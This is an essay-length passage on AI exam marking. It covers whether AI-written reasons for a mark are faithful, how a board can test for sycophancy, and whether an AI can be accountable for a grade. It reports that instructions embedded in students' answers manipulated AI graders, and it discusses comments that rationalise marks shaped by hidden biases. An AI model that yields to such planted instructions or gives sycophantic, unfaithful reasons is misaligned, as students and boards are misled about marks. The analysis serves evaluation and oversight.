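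But students can have both accuracy and accountability, because a board can use the more accurate marker and still answer for the marks it awards. Accountability also lets students get wrong marks corrected. AlGhamdi, for example, let every student whose paper Claude Code had marked ask for a full human re-marking without giving a reason. The objection does succeed against anyone who would reject a more accurate system merely because nobody can blame it.

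### What better reliability changes

If the AI system replaces the examiners in this example, 300 fewer students get a seriously wrong mark. Fewer marks need correcting, so students and appeal panels less often have to call on whoever is accountable. This is a large benefit, and the inconsistency of human marking is one reason to consider delegating some of it to AI.

But the remaining 200 mistakes may be harder to find. If two examiners each get 5% of scripts seriously wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on only 0.25% of scripts, or 25 in 10,000. A second examiner would expose most of the first one's 500 mistakes. An AI system that makes the same mistakes every time would expose none of its own 200 by marking the scripts again. In AlGhamdi's study, the second run was slightly more generous than the first. Using another company's model might not help much either,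 since the LLMs in the Thai study came from many companies and still mostly erred in the same direction.

Reliability also affects whether a board is negligent, in the ordinary sense of taking too little care. A board has a good reason to use a system if it has tested the system on its own exam, with students like its own, and found a serious error rate of 2%, compared with 5% for examiners. It might even be careless to ignore that result. Figures from a different subject would be a much weaker justification. Williamson argues that the evidence should be specific to the qualification, and that boards need more of it when the stakes are higher and the AI system has more influence on the result.

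Anyone who knows about a bias has a duty to do something about it. Claude Code's smaller bias, 0.68 marks in 20, equals 3.4 marks in 100. The disputed essay got 48 and failed by two marks. If a board knew that its system was too harsh by 3.4 marks and did not adjust the marks, it could hardly defend the 48 by pointing to a correlation of 0.97.

A more reliable system also makes it harder to justify overruling it on a hunch. Suppose an examiner with the 5% error rate reads all 10,000 scripts without seeing the AI marks, and that the examiner's mistakes are independent of the system's. Only the examiner will be seriously wrong on 490 scripts, only the system on 190, and both on 10. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the examiner about 72% of the time, so a vague feeling that the AI mark is too low isn't much of a reason to change it. But a specific reason can be enough. Claude Code once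 gave a student credit for a multiple-choice answer that the student had crossed out, and anybody who looked at the page could see the mistake. An examiner also needs a reason to defer to the system, because if she always did so, she would let through its 190 errors on scripts that she had marked correctly.

Even if the board tests the system carefully and its examiners overrule it only for good reasons, some of the 200 wrong marks will probably get through. The board can tell the regulator that the system makes fewer serious mistakes than examiners do, which is a good reason to use it, but that does not explain to a student why their essay got 48. Making 200 mistakes instead of 500 does not make the system accountable for them. When the board chose the system, it knew roughly how many students would get a seriously wrong mark, though it could not know which ones. It must at least answer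 for that choice and for giving those students a way to have their marks corrected.

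## Giving the reasons for a mark

A student who asks an LLM why an essay got 48 will get an answer within seconds, and it will probably be polite, detailed and relevant to the essay. That may or may not make the system accountable for the mark, because "the reasons for the mark" can mean several things.

### Three replies to one student

Suppose the comment on the essay reads "The argument is clear, but it rests on a single example", and the mark scheme requires a range of evidence for a mark of 50 or above.

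The comment may be a justification, which shows that the mark fits the mark scheme. It doesn't matter who writes a justification or when. A colleague who has never seen the essay before can justify a mark of 48 given by an examiner who has since died. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually made it. A justification of the 48 needs only normative reasons. *Justifiability and AI* relies on this distinction in arguing that justifiable AI is a goal worth pursuing.

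A justification can be weaker than it looks, because a comment such as "Clear argument, single example" might fit a 44 or a 49. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and LLMs grade law exams, Nagl (2026) proposes that an AI marker should quote a passage from the answer for every criterion, but notes that somebody still has to judge whether the passage meets the criterion.

The comment may instead be a true report of what produced the mark. Suppose the system gave the essay 48 partly because of misspelt names, although the mark scheme gives no marks for spelling. The comment could still be a fair justification, since the essay does have only one example, but it would be false as a report. A true report would mention the spelling, which would be a poor justification for the mark, but the student would want to read it because it would be grounds for an appeal.

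Finally, the comment may express a commitment. The marker gives the single example as a reason for the mark and must be ready to defend or withdraw that reason. If the student points to a second example on page three, the marker must either change the mark or explain why that example doesn't count. The marker must also treat other essays with one example the same way, as Austin thought verdicts required.

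People can commit themselves to reasons without being able to report everything that influenced them. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor, whose clients often follow advice without a detailed account of the reasoning behind it. The solicitor is still prepared to explain and justify the advice if required.

### How an LLM comes to write its reasons

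An LLM writes comments on an essay the same way it writes anything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the mark scheme, the essay and the instructions, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the comment is complete.

If the model is told to give the mark first, "48" is already in the text when it starts on the reasons. It then writes reasons that could plausibly follow this essay and a mark of 48. Those reasons cannot have produced the mark, because they did not exist when the model gave it. If the model is told to give the reasons first, they can influence the mark. But the essay's misspelt names are still in the text, and they might lower the mark directly or make the model more likely to write that the evidence is thin.

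Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what led to the output. Two papers from 2023 already raised doubts about the faithfulness of LLMs' explanations. Williamson cites one, by Turpin and colleagues, for the point that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, need not match the process that produced the answer. In the other, Naismith and colleagues warned that GPT-4's reasons for its essay ratings might be rationalisations of decisions that depended on biasing features.

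GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have since trained reasoning models to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Williamson cites Chen and colleagues (2025) for the same doubt about reported reasoning, that it does not necessarily reflect how a system reached its solution. Many reports may still be accurate, and newer models may do better. However, a convincing comment is poor evidence of faithfulness, because a good rationalisation would be convincing too.

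A board can test for this without understanding the model's calculations. It could take 100 essays, misspell ten words in a copy of each, and have the system mark both versions. If the copies get three fewer marks on average and the comments mention only evidence and structure, the comments have left out something that affected the marks. The sentence asking for full marks that Karjus and colleagues added to their essays would suit such a test well, because a faithful comment would have to give that sentence as the reason for the higher mark.

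The student might also go back to the system in August and ask why it gave 48 in June. In a new session, the model has only the text it is given, so it is in much the same position as any other reader of the essay. Within a single session, the model's later calculations can use some intermediate results of the earlier ones, so it may have some access to what produced the mark. A reader can't tell how much from the fluency of its explanation.

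Confidence is one of the easier self-reports to check. If a system reports 90% confidence that each of its marks is within three points of a senior examiner's, about nine in ten should be. Williamson reports that the confidence LLMs express is not always reliable. LLMs also calculate probabilities, but these are for the next token and do not measure whether the resulting text is true. A model could give "48" a very high probability of coming next even if the essay deserved 54.

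### Looking inside the marker

A system's own comments may not reflect what affected the mark, so researchers can try to find out in other ways. Saliency methods estimate how much each part of an essay contributed. One of them, LIME, makes many copies of the essay with different words missing, has the system mark them all, and fits a simple formula to the results. For the disputed essay, the formula might suggest that "Parliment" lowered the score by half a mark and "for example" raised it by a whole mark.

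This could be very useful to a board. If misspellings lowered marks across hundreds of essays, the board would have found a bias that didn't show in the comments. It is less useful to the student, who can't argue with "for example: +1" because it doesn't show whether the example was good. Williamson cites a 2024 judgement by Lottridge and colleagues that saliency values could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily. She also warns that an explanation from a separate model, such as LIME's formula, can be misleading about the original system.

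A concept bottleneck model takes a different approach, in which the stated reasons determine the mark. The model first scores the essay on concepts that people understand, and then calculates the mark from those scores alone. A simple version might score argument, evidence and expression out of 10 and combine them like this:

mark = 5 × argument + 3 × evidence + 2 × expression

If the essay scores 4 for argument, 4 for evidence and 8 for expression, its mark is 20 + 12 + 16 = 48. If the evidence deserved 6, the mark would be 54. The student can see which score to dispute and how many marks the change would add, which an ordinary LLM comment may not show.

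Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, built a more elaborate model of this kind and tested it on three sets of graded answers, one of which contained 17,292 essays. Their best version gave the right grade, out of six, to 64% of the test essays, compared with 62% for an ordinary model built on the same language model. The transparency therefore did not reduce accuracy. To check that the concept scores determined the grades, the researchers replaced some of them with wrong scores. When they replaced the most, accuracy fell by 30 to 45 percentage points, but replacing scores with the correct ones made little difference.

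The formula shows how a 4 for evidence becomes 12 marks, but a neural network produces the 4, and the student can ask why it wasn't a 6. In the best version, the concept scores for the essays matched the reference scores only about 64% of the time. Two LLMs drafted those reference scores and three experts reviewed them, so they can be disputed too.

The model also adjusts each concept score based on the others before it calculates the grade. This makes statistical sense if the individual scores are noisy, and Zhao and colleagues discourage the model from linking concepts without good evidence. But an essay's score for evidence can still change because of its score for expression. When an examiner does this, teachers criticize it as the halo effect.

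Some researchers would accept a partial explanation. Williamson reports that Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that AI scoring should count as valid if a significant portion of its features are explainable and relevant, and its scores are at least as accurate as human ones. This might be a sensible standard for deciding whether to use a system, but it doesn't help a student who lost two marks because of features that nobody can explain.

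### Whether examiners are any less opaque

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often don't know why they made a decision. When they give reasons, they usually name a few important factors and leave out the mental process that led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at this level should generally be enough from AI too.

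In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises in order to oppose it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that these systems should be more transparent.

Research on marking gives some support to the claim that human grading is opaque, at least when an examiner works alone. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with answer length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and in which graders moved towards a grade they had already seen. An examiner is unlikely to mention such influences in her comments, so her comments may reflect the real reasons for a grade no more faithfully than an LLM's do.

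Williamson describes two replies. Maclure (2021) objects that Zerilli and colleagues consider only how individuals reason. A judge may be biased or inconsistent, but courts have procedures meant to correct for this, and people reason better within such institutions than alone. Exam boards likewise have standardisation, seeds and appeals.

Two studies in Nagl's survey show how much averaging several graders' marks or using a point scheme can make grading more consistent. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one.

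But a board can also test an AI system with seeds, have an examiner mark the same scripts, and hear appeals against its marks, so Maclure's reply is not a reason to keep AI out of marking. It does mean that a board cannot excuse an unexplained AI mark by saying that examiners' brains are mysterious too, because the board has spent years building procedures to make up for that.

Adams (2023) replies that other people's explanation of a decision can be just as good as the decision-maker's own. Human decisions follow social norms that other people know. Suppose an examiner can't say why she gave the essay 48, but learned during standardisation that a single example counts as limited evidence. A colleague who went through the same training can often work out her reason. An LLM has learned from human writing and may have picked up many of the same norms, but the board would have to test whether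 its marks follow them.

Shared norms may explain why the disputed essay got a 48 and not a 70, but they probably can't explain why it got a 48 and not a 52. Nagl describes a study of 15 German law scripts, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had the model solution but no point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, even though the graders presumably shared most of the norms of German legal education.

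*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also denies that people and AI systems are equally opaque. Reasons are regulative, roughly, if giving them affects what the giver does next. An examiner who has told one student that a single example is not enough will probably feel bound to apply the same standard to the next student. Her explanation may then describe her marking better a week later than when she gave it. An LLM's comment on one essay doesn't affect the next mark it gives unless somebody includes the comment in its next instructions.

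Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard in certain situations. That isn't necessary for the disputed essay. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to demand a complete causal history of the 48 from an AI system when no examiner could supply one. But their point applies only to demands for a true report of how the mark came about. A student who wants somebody to stand by the 48 or withdraw it is asking for what students already ask of examiners and boards.

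### When the mark changes under challenge

Suppose the student writes to the system, "You missed my second example on page three." The system apologises and raises the mark to 54. If the example is good, a marker committed to the original reason ought to do the same. Now suppose another student, whose essay also got 48 and really has only one example, writes, "I worked very hard on this and I'm sure it deserves a pass." The system again apologises and raises the mark to 54. It seems to have given way to pressure the second time, and it may have done so the first time.

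Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user. To separate it from responsiveness to reasons, a board could send the system sound objections and empty ones, all equally insistent, and compare the results:

responsiveness = share of marks changed after sound objections − share changed after empty objections

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system changes 80% of its marks after sound objections and 70% after empty ones, while an examiner changes 60% and 5%. The system corrects more of its mistakes and may seem more open-minded. But responsiveness is the difference between the two rates, which is only 10 percentage points for the system and 55 for the examiner. A system that never changed a mark would score zero, the same as one that always agreed. Some of the objections should be that a mark is too generous, because a marker who responds to reasons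 must sometimes lower a mark.

Attacks on AI graders provide some related evidence. Nagl cites a study of graders that used rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. Instructions embedded in the answers succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average. The graders received these instructions before they gave a mark, so the result doesn't measure how they would handle a complaint afterwards. But the attacks often worked even though an order to award marks puts pressure on a grader without giving a reason.

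Human markers can also give in when challenged, which is partly why exam systems restrict the grounds for changing a mark. In England, reviewers must find a marking error before changing one. In Germany, Nagl explains, examiners must personally reconsider their evaluation when a candidate raises substantiated objections, and giving written reasons does not replace this. A board could write a similar restriction into an AI system's instructions and measure whether the system responded better to challenges.

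A system that responded well to objections in one conversation might still fail to act on them elsewhere. If the student's second example shows that the system has been overlooking short examples, other students have probably lost marks in the same way. An examiner who realises this can go back to the other students' essays. Nagl proposes that when somebody corrects a rubric during marking, every script graded under the old version should be regraded on the changed criteria. A system's chat with one student doesn't normally affect its other chats, so the students who didn't complain would keep their low marks unless the board acted.

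### Supplying reasons and owing them

An AI system can supply much of what is needed to explain the mark of 48. It can draft a justification and find the relevant passages. If the board has set it up suitably, it can also provide scores for each criterion, marks from repeated runs, and a record of its instructions and model version. An examiner who marked hundreds of essays in June might remember much less.

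However, a system can supply reasons without owing them to anyone. If an examiner gave the 48 without any AI, the student could still paste the essay and the mark scheme into a chatbot and ask it to defend the mark. The chatbot might write a better defence than the examiner could, but the examiner or the board, not the chatbot, would owe the student one. The chatbot could have written the same defence if it had proposed the mark itself, so the defence alone can't show that it was meeting an obligation.

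It is easier to see who owes an explanation when none arrives. If the examiner ignores the board's questions about the 48, she has failed in her duty. If the AI system is offline on results day, the student has a complaint against the board, and the board can't answer it by blaming the software. The board is also responsible if the explanation is wrong, because once it sends the student a comment that the system drafted, it has given that comment as its own reason. If there really is a good second example on page three, the board has to withdraw the comment and look again at the mark. Before sending a comment, the board should find out whether anyone there is willing to defend it.

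More faithful comments would help AI systems report what affected their marks, and greater responsiveness would help them reconsider those marks. Both improvements would help the people who have to answer for the marks. For a system to owe the student reasons itself, it would also have to be able to have obligations, which depends on what kind of agent it is.

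## Whether an AI system can be a responsible agent

An agent is roughly anything that can be the source of an action, and a responsible agent is one that people can sensibly praise, blame or ask for its reasons. A dog that steals food is probably an agent, but not a responsible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing observes that philosophers usually explain responsibility by describing human agents whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. A marking system doesn't fit that description very well.

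The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn and act without an operator. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) point out that moral responsibility typically requires more than this, such as a capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. A system that marks 10,000 scripts without an operator is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but this doesn't show that it can be morally responsible for the grades.

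### Five conditions

Hakli and Mäkelä list 24 capacities that people have proposed as requirements for moral agency, including empathy and weakness of will, though they don't claim that each one is necessary. Five broader conditions cover most of what matters in deciding whether an AI system is responsible for a mark. Suppose an LLM proposed the disputed 48 after receiving the mark scheme, the essay and an instruction to mark it.

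**Control over the act.** According to the Prindle Institute (2022), some philosophers think the ability to control or choose one's actions is central to moral responsibility. An examiner can choose a different mark, or put a script aside because she recognises her nephew's handwriting. The variation in an LLM's marks from one run to the next is no more a choice than a roll of the dice. Refusing to mark would be better evidence of control. An LLM can write that it shouldn't mark an essay, but only if the exam board's software accepts replies other than numbers. So a marking system may have a little control over the mark, and the board partly decides how much.

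**Knowledge of what is at stake**

An LLM can sensibly describe what failing an exam may do to a student. But if its instructions don't mention the pass mark, it can't know that 48 is a fail. The exam board can easily add it, and examiners in England often don't know the grade boundaries when they mark either. It is harder to say whether a system that writes sensibly about disappointment understands it.

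John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza are most closely associated with the condition that a responsible agent must be responsive to reasons. Such an agent recognises reasons and acts on them, and would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Véliz (2021) claims in *Moral zombies* that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only programme it. That is true of an older scoring engine with fixed weights, but much less obviously true of an LLM, which may change a mark after a sound objection, although a change made out of sycophancy can look the same.

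A responsible agent must also respond to moral reasons. An exam board could test for this by putting an unfair rule in a trial mark scheme, such as taking five marks off anyone who uses a regional dialect. A conscientious examiner would complain. An LLM that applied the rule without comment would be following the mark scheme but not responding to the reasons for having a fair one.

**A grasp of norms as binding.** An examiner who feels bound by the mark scheme thinks she has done something wrong when she ignores it, even if nobody notices. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom that shows what a machine may lack. A small child walks into a room, announces that the house is on fire, and starts playing with a teddy bear. She has said the words without understanding what they commit her to. An LLM that apologises for overlooking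 a second example in one essay, and then overlooks one in the next, seems to have a similar lack of understanding.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz draw on Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which includes a commitment not to repeat the same sort of wrong. A marking system that retains nothing from one essay to the next cannot honour this commitment, however well it words the apology.

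**Ownership of the commitments acted on.** GPT-4.1 stayed generous even when Karjus and colleagues told it to be strict. This looks a little like a character trait, though a thermometer that always reads a degree too high is just as consistent. Generosity would more plausibly be the system's own commitment if the system could weigh it against strictness and stick to its conclusion. An LLM can write a good defence of either on request, so it is hard to know whether it is committed to one of them.

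Of these tests, current marking systems come closest to passing the one for responsiveness to reasons, and the evidence is weakest for norms and ownership. Some philosophers think that no system of this kind could be responsible, however well it performed.

### Telling someone a mark

Flenady and Sparrow (2025) argue in *Cut the bullshit* that generative AI is a "constitutively irresponsible" source of claims to knowledge. Their argument concerns testimony, which is the act of telling somebody that something is so:

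1. Anyone who gives testimony takes on a responsibility to defend it with further reasons.
2. Only a moral agent can take on that responsibility.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot give testimony.

Human bullshitters may not care whether they can defend what they say, but other people can still hold them to it. Flenady and Sparrow think nobody can hold generative AI to what it outputs. If they are right, a system that outputs "48" has not told the student anything about the essay.

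The AI's mark of 48 could still be useful. Sparrow and Flenady allow that if an AI has only ever output "it is raining" when it was raining, that output is evidence of rain, just as wet umbrellas are. A board could likewise treat the 48 as evidence that the essay is worth about 48, but someone other than the AI would then have to tell the student that the essay is worth that.

Flenady and Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the premise that machines are not moral agents, which they do little to defend themselves. They say the belief is widespread, cite four earlier works, and remark that it would make no sense to send a military drone to jail. *Bullshit universities* goes further and infers that because machines are not moral agents, they cannot act at all, and their sentences are therefore meaningless. This inference is hard to accept, because a dog that fetches a ball has done something,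 although hardly anyone thinks it is a moral agent.

Their critics have mostly attacked other parts of the case. Flenady and Sparrow use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage where Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to. Routledge (2025) objects in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that chatbots have no such ulterior motive, so the concept doesn't apply to them. An actor rehearsing lines is also indifferent to their truth, but isn't bullshitting. Routledge adds that a chatbot can track the truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north by responding to a magnetic field. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

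Plate and Hutson (2025) published a rebuttal of Flenady and Sparrow called *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*. They argue that Flenady and Sparrow confuse human intent with a statistical process, and that people have learned for centuries from tools that have no agency. They also think that Flenady and Sparrow idealise relationships between teachers and students, which are often impersonal in large universities.

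These are good reasons to avoid the word "bullshit", and Plate and Hutson are surely right that a source of knowledge, such as a textbook, needn't be a moral agent. But a student can't ask a compass or a textbook to defend itself, so the comparisons don't show that a chatbot can answer for a mark. Settling whether it can requires an argument about moral agency itself. Two of the works that Flenady and Sparrow cite, one by Véliz and one by Hakli and Mäkelä, contain such an argument.

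### Whether a marker has to feel anything

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, betray their friends and apologise without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms resemble them in some of what they do, and that neither can be moral agents:

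1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she can't prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. Her most important premise is that valuing requires feeling. She supports it with the example of a zombie standing on someone's foot. If the person says that it hurts and the zombie steps off, Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the person's reason, since it has no idea what pain is.

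The example works less well for marking. Suppose a zombie examiner gives the essay 48, and the student points to a second example on page three. The zombie reads it, agrees that it counts as evidence and changes the mark. That reason concerned the essay, not anyone's pain, so it is unclear what the zombie failed to understand. If the student then says that the wrong mark made her miserable all summer, and the zombie says it is sorry, Véliz's doubt seems much stronger.

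Véliz's argument therefore better supports the view that an unfeeling system cannot be accountable in Shoemaker's narrow sense, which involves regard for other people, than the view that it cannot be answerable for its reasons. Véliz could reply that a marker must at least care about getting marks right. Conscientious examiners sometimes mark carefully without feeling much about it, though they are still capable of minding a mistake.

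Véliz also worries that, in practice, treating algorithms as moral agents may let those who design and commission them escape responsibility for the harm they do. Wasserziehr similarly warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that humanising AI systems helps their creators dodge responsibility. A board should consider this danger before telling students that "the AI" decided their marks, but the danger is not evidence about whether an AI system is a moral agent.

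### Whether design rules responsibility out

Hakli and Mäkelä noticed that when a philosopher argues that robots cannot be responsible because they lack some capacity, a roboticist tends to promise to build it into the next generation. They therefore grant that robots could have every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values, and argue that a robot might still not be responsible.

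Their argument depends on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers to spend more of it on other things. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into adopting Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Although their minds are now alike in every relevant way, Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how Beth acquired her values.

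Applied to robots, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on values that others engineered into it and that it cannot shed.
3. A robot must have some engineered goal that it cannot shed, or it would have no motivation to do or learn anything.
4. So a robot is not responsible for actions that stem from that goal.

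Hakli and Mäkelä repeated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also ask whether people and robots could together form a responsible group. Their crucial claim is that engineering a robot's goals is more like brainwashing Beth than like bringing up a child. To illustrate the difference, they describe a tyrannical soldier who raises his son to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and ends up as a peace activist. His father shaped him but didn't fix his values permanently.

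An agent can seem compelled to have its values even if it never had any others. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain unsheddable values already in place. His example answers the possible objection that Beth, unlike a new robot, had values of her own to lose.

A more serious problem is that people can't give up all their values either. Most parents couldn't stop caring about their children however hard they tried, probably largely because of evolution. A parent who cheats to get a child into university is still responsible for cheating. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution isn't a person, because on Mele's account the source of a compelled value needn't be an agent. They would have to explain why engineering undermines responsibility when evolution doesn't.

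Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers have long discussed imaginary people designed to act in a certain way, and have given several replies to the claim that such people aren't responsible. Gudmunsen thinks each reply leaves room for responsible machines, although some replies make them much harder to design than others.

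The engineered goal is also harder to find in an LLM than in the robots that Hakli and Mäkelä had in mind. Their example is a reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour so that the system can learn to score higher. Developers may use one to train an LLM, but it normally isn't running when the LLM marks an essay. Training leaves the LLM with tendencies that it can't change by deciding to. These may still count as values it cannot shed, if they are values at all. If a developer deliberately trained a system to mark harshly, that would count against the system's independence.

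### Ways of holding a machine responsible

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a "mind-less morality". On their definition, which Véliz quotes, an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source. To be responsible as well, it must have the relevant intentional states, such as meaning to do harm. On this view, an artificial agent could be accountable without being responsible.

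On Floridi and Sanders's definition, the marking system might be accountable for a wrong 48 because the mark came from it. That would be a reason to examine the system and perhaps stop using it. But the definition doesn't require anyone to question the system or get a reply, so it doesn't describe the relationship that Bovens calls accountability. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already involves evaluating it as responsible. Whether or not that is right, this sense of "accountable" does not help the student, who could still have nobody to write to about the mark.

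*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) more ambitiously tries to show how people might hold AI systems responsible by the standards of contemporary theories, though its subtitle concedes that in some ways they cannot. Tigard describes a view on which responsibility is a process, and holding someone responsible comes before being responsible. This view has some merit, since parents hold small children to their promises before the children fully understand what a promise is, and this helps them to learn.

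Perhaps people could help a marking system become responsible by treating it as if it already were, as they do with children. A student could challenge its reasons, and a board could expect it to mark the next essay consistently. But this works with children because the child who is told off is the one who later remembers it. If the developer collects complaints about an LLM and trains a better version, it isn't obvious that the system people complained to has learned anything. The process must also be able to fail, since people blame printers for faults without making them responsible agents.

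Functionalists hold that something counts as an agent because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. On this view, if a system recognised reasons, kept its commitments and corrected its mistakes as a good examiner does, that would be enough to make it a responsible agent. Véliz doubts that a machine would do these things, because it would follow proxies for moral reasons. For example, a machine programmed not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, would refuse to vaccinate children.

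This mistake is typical of a system with a short list of explicit rules, and an LLM would be unlikely to make it. But LLMs also use proxies, such as the definitions Claude Code rewarded in AlGhamdi's exam. Examiners use proxies too, however, and with enough testing a board can find and reduce them. If a system ever responded as well as a good examiner in every case, Véliz could no longer appeal to proxies and would have to rely on the claim that feeling is necessary.

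Another kind of functionalism applies to the whole system of people and technology rather than to the machine alone. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats moral responsibility as a role within that system, shared by human and artificial agents. This may well describe how an AI-assisted mark is produced, but it is less helpful when the mark is wrong, because everyone who shares the responsibility can blame someone else.

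### What could change

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy. They say these systems work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives and lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires, but they do not rule out that future systems could be different. Flenady and Sparrow say that generative AI cannot "even potentially" be held accountable, which is a much stronger claim and needs a stronger argument.

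The five conditions differ in how far better engineering could help:

| Condition | What a better marking system might do | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decline a script, or ask for a second reader | Whether it chose to, or a developer had in effect chosen for it |
| Knowledge of the stakes | Recognise when a small error could decide whether a student passes | Whether it understands what failing is like |
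| Responsiveness to reasons | Change marks after sound objections and hardly ever after empty ones | Whether it responds to moral reasons as well as to the mark scheme |
| Norms as binding | Remember a mistake and reopen the other scripts it affected | Whether it takes itself to be bound or only behaves as if it did |
| Ownership | Reconsider its own strictness and keep to its conclusion | Whether values that somebody engineered can be its own |

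Much of the middle column requires memory and permissions more than greater intelligence. A board could already give a system a record of its past marks and let it reopen scripts. The board could then test whether the system keeps to what it tells one student when it marks another student's script. Passing that test would answer the complaint that the system's commitments last only as long as the conversation.

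A more capable system would not answer Hakli and Mäkelä's objection, because they grant the capacities and object to the system's history. If they are right, no future product will be responsible as long as somebody engineers its basic goals. Véliz holds that nothing without feeling can be responsible, even in principle, but she rules out machines in general only for now. She allows that machines may one day be so like us that caution is warranted, though she suspects they would need bodies similar to ours. Better marking would not show that a machine feels, since a zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing, could mark as well as anyone.

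Neither argument settles the question. The comparison between design and brainwashing is doubtful, and feeling seems less necessary for defending a mark than for understanding the harm it did. So it is not obviously impossible for an AI system to answer for its reasons. But nobody has shown that a current marking system keeps the commitments that answering for a mark involves, and a board that relied on one to keep them would be risking students' grades.

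### Which system gave the 48?

Magnus and colleagues raise a difficulty that a longer memory might not solve. To apologize, one must have a belief about oneself, and they doubt that chatbots have the self-awareness behind such beliefs. Chatbots can often interpret pronouns correctly, concluding from "I am angry" that the speaker is angry, not the listener. But if a system writes "I gave your essay too low a mark", it isn't even clear what "I" refers to.

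The responsible agent could be the model, meaning the trained network. But a hospital may be using the same model to draft letters, and the harsh mark may have come from a line in the exam board's instructions. The word "model" is also imprecise, because developers keep a product's name when they replace the network behind it. If the version that marked the essay in June is gone by August, its successor can explain the mark of 48 only as one examiner would explain another's.

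Suppose the responsible agent is one exact version of the AI system. If the developer has kept a copy, the board could find that version and question it. But retraining it to mark better would produce a different version, so the version that made the mistake could never itself improve.

The most literal candidate for the responsible agent is the running copy of the system, since a particular session produced the mark. But an exam board might run a thousand sessions at once, each marking one essay, so no session could have treated two students inconsistently, and all of them would have ended by the time anyone complained.

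The best candidate is probably the whole product, meaning a version of the model with the board's prompt, settings and mark scheme. A change to any of these could have changed the 48, and a board can store the combination and test it again. Magnus and colleagues note that different versions of a chatbot, and even the same chatbot at different times, give different results, so the board would have to record the combination exactly. But the board wrote the prompt and chose the settings, so when the student questions the product, she is partly questioning the board's work.

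People also change, and an exam board can replace its whole staff and remain the same board, partly because laws and records determine what counts as the same organisation. A regulator could similarly give each marking system a registration number that stayed the same through updates. That would settle which system the student should complain about, but it would not enable the system to reply.

### The rule against AI authors

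Academic journals commonly refuse to list AI systems as authors, because authors are accountable for their work. Flenady and Sparrow explain why a name matters by citing Plato's complaint that a written text cannot defend itself and always needs its "father" to help it. Universities deal with this by attaching texts to authors whose institutions are known and whom readers can contact, so readers know who ought to reply, even though the author may not.

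Journals' rule against AI authors doesn't prove that AI systems aren't accountable. It combines the claim that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work with the claim that an AI system can't. Journals are entitled to decide the first. They could have used authorship only to record who did the writing, in which case an LLM might sometimes have qualified. The second is a claim about AI systems, and a journal can't make it true by adopting a policy. If every journal allowed AI authors, the systems would be no more able to take responsibility for what they write.

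The rule is also about more than who can answer a letter. Journals sometimes list an author who died before publication and leave the surviving authors to deal with questions. The dead author took responsibility for the work while alive, or at least could have. An AI system might reply to every letter without ever having taken responsibility for anything.

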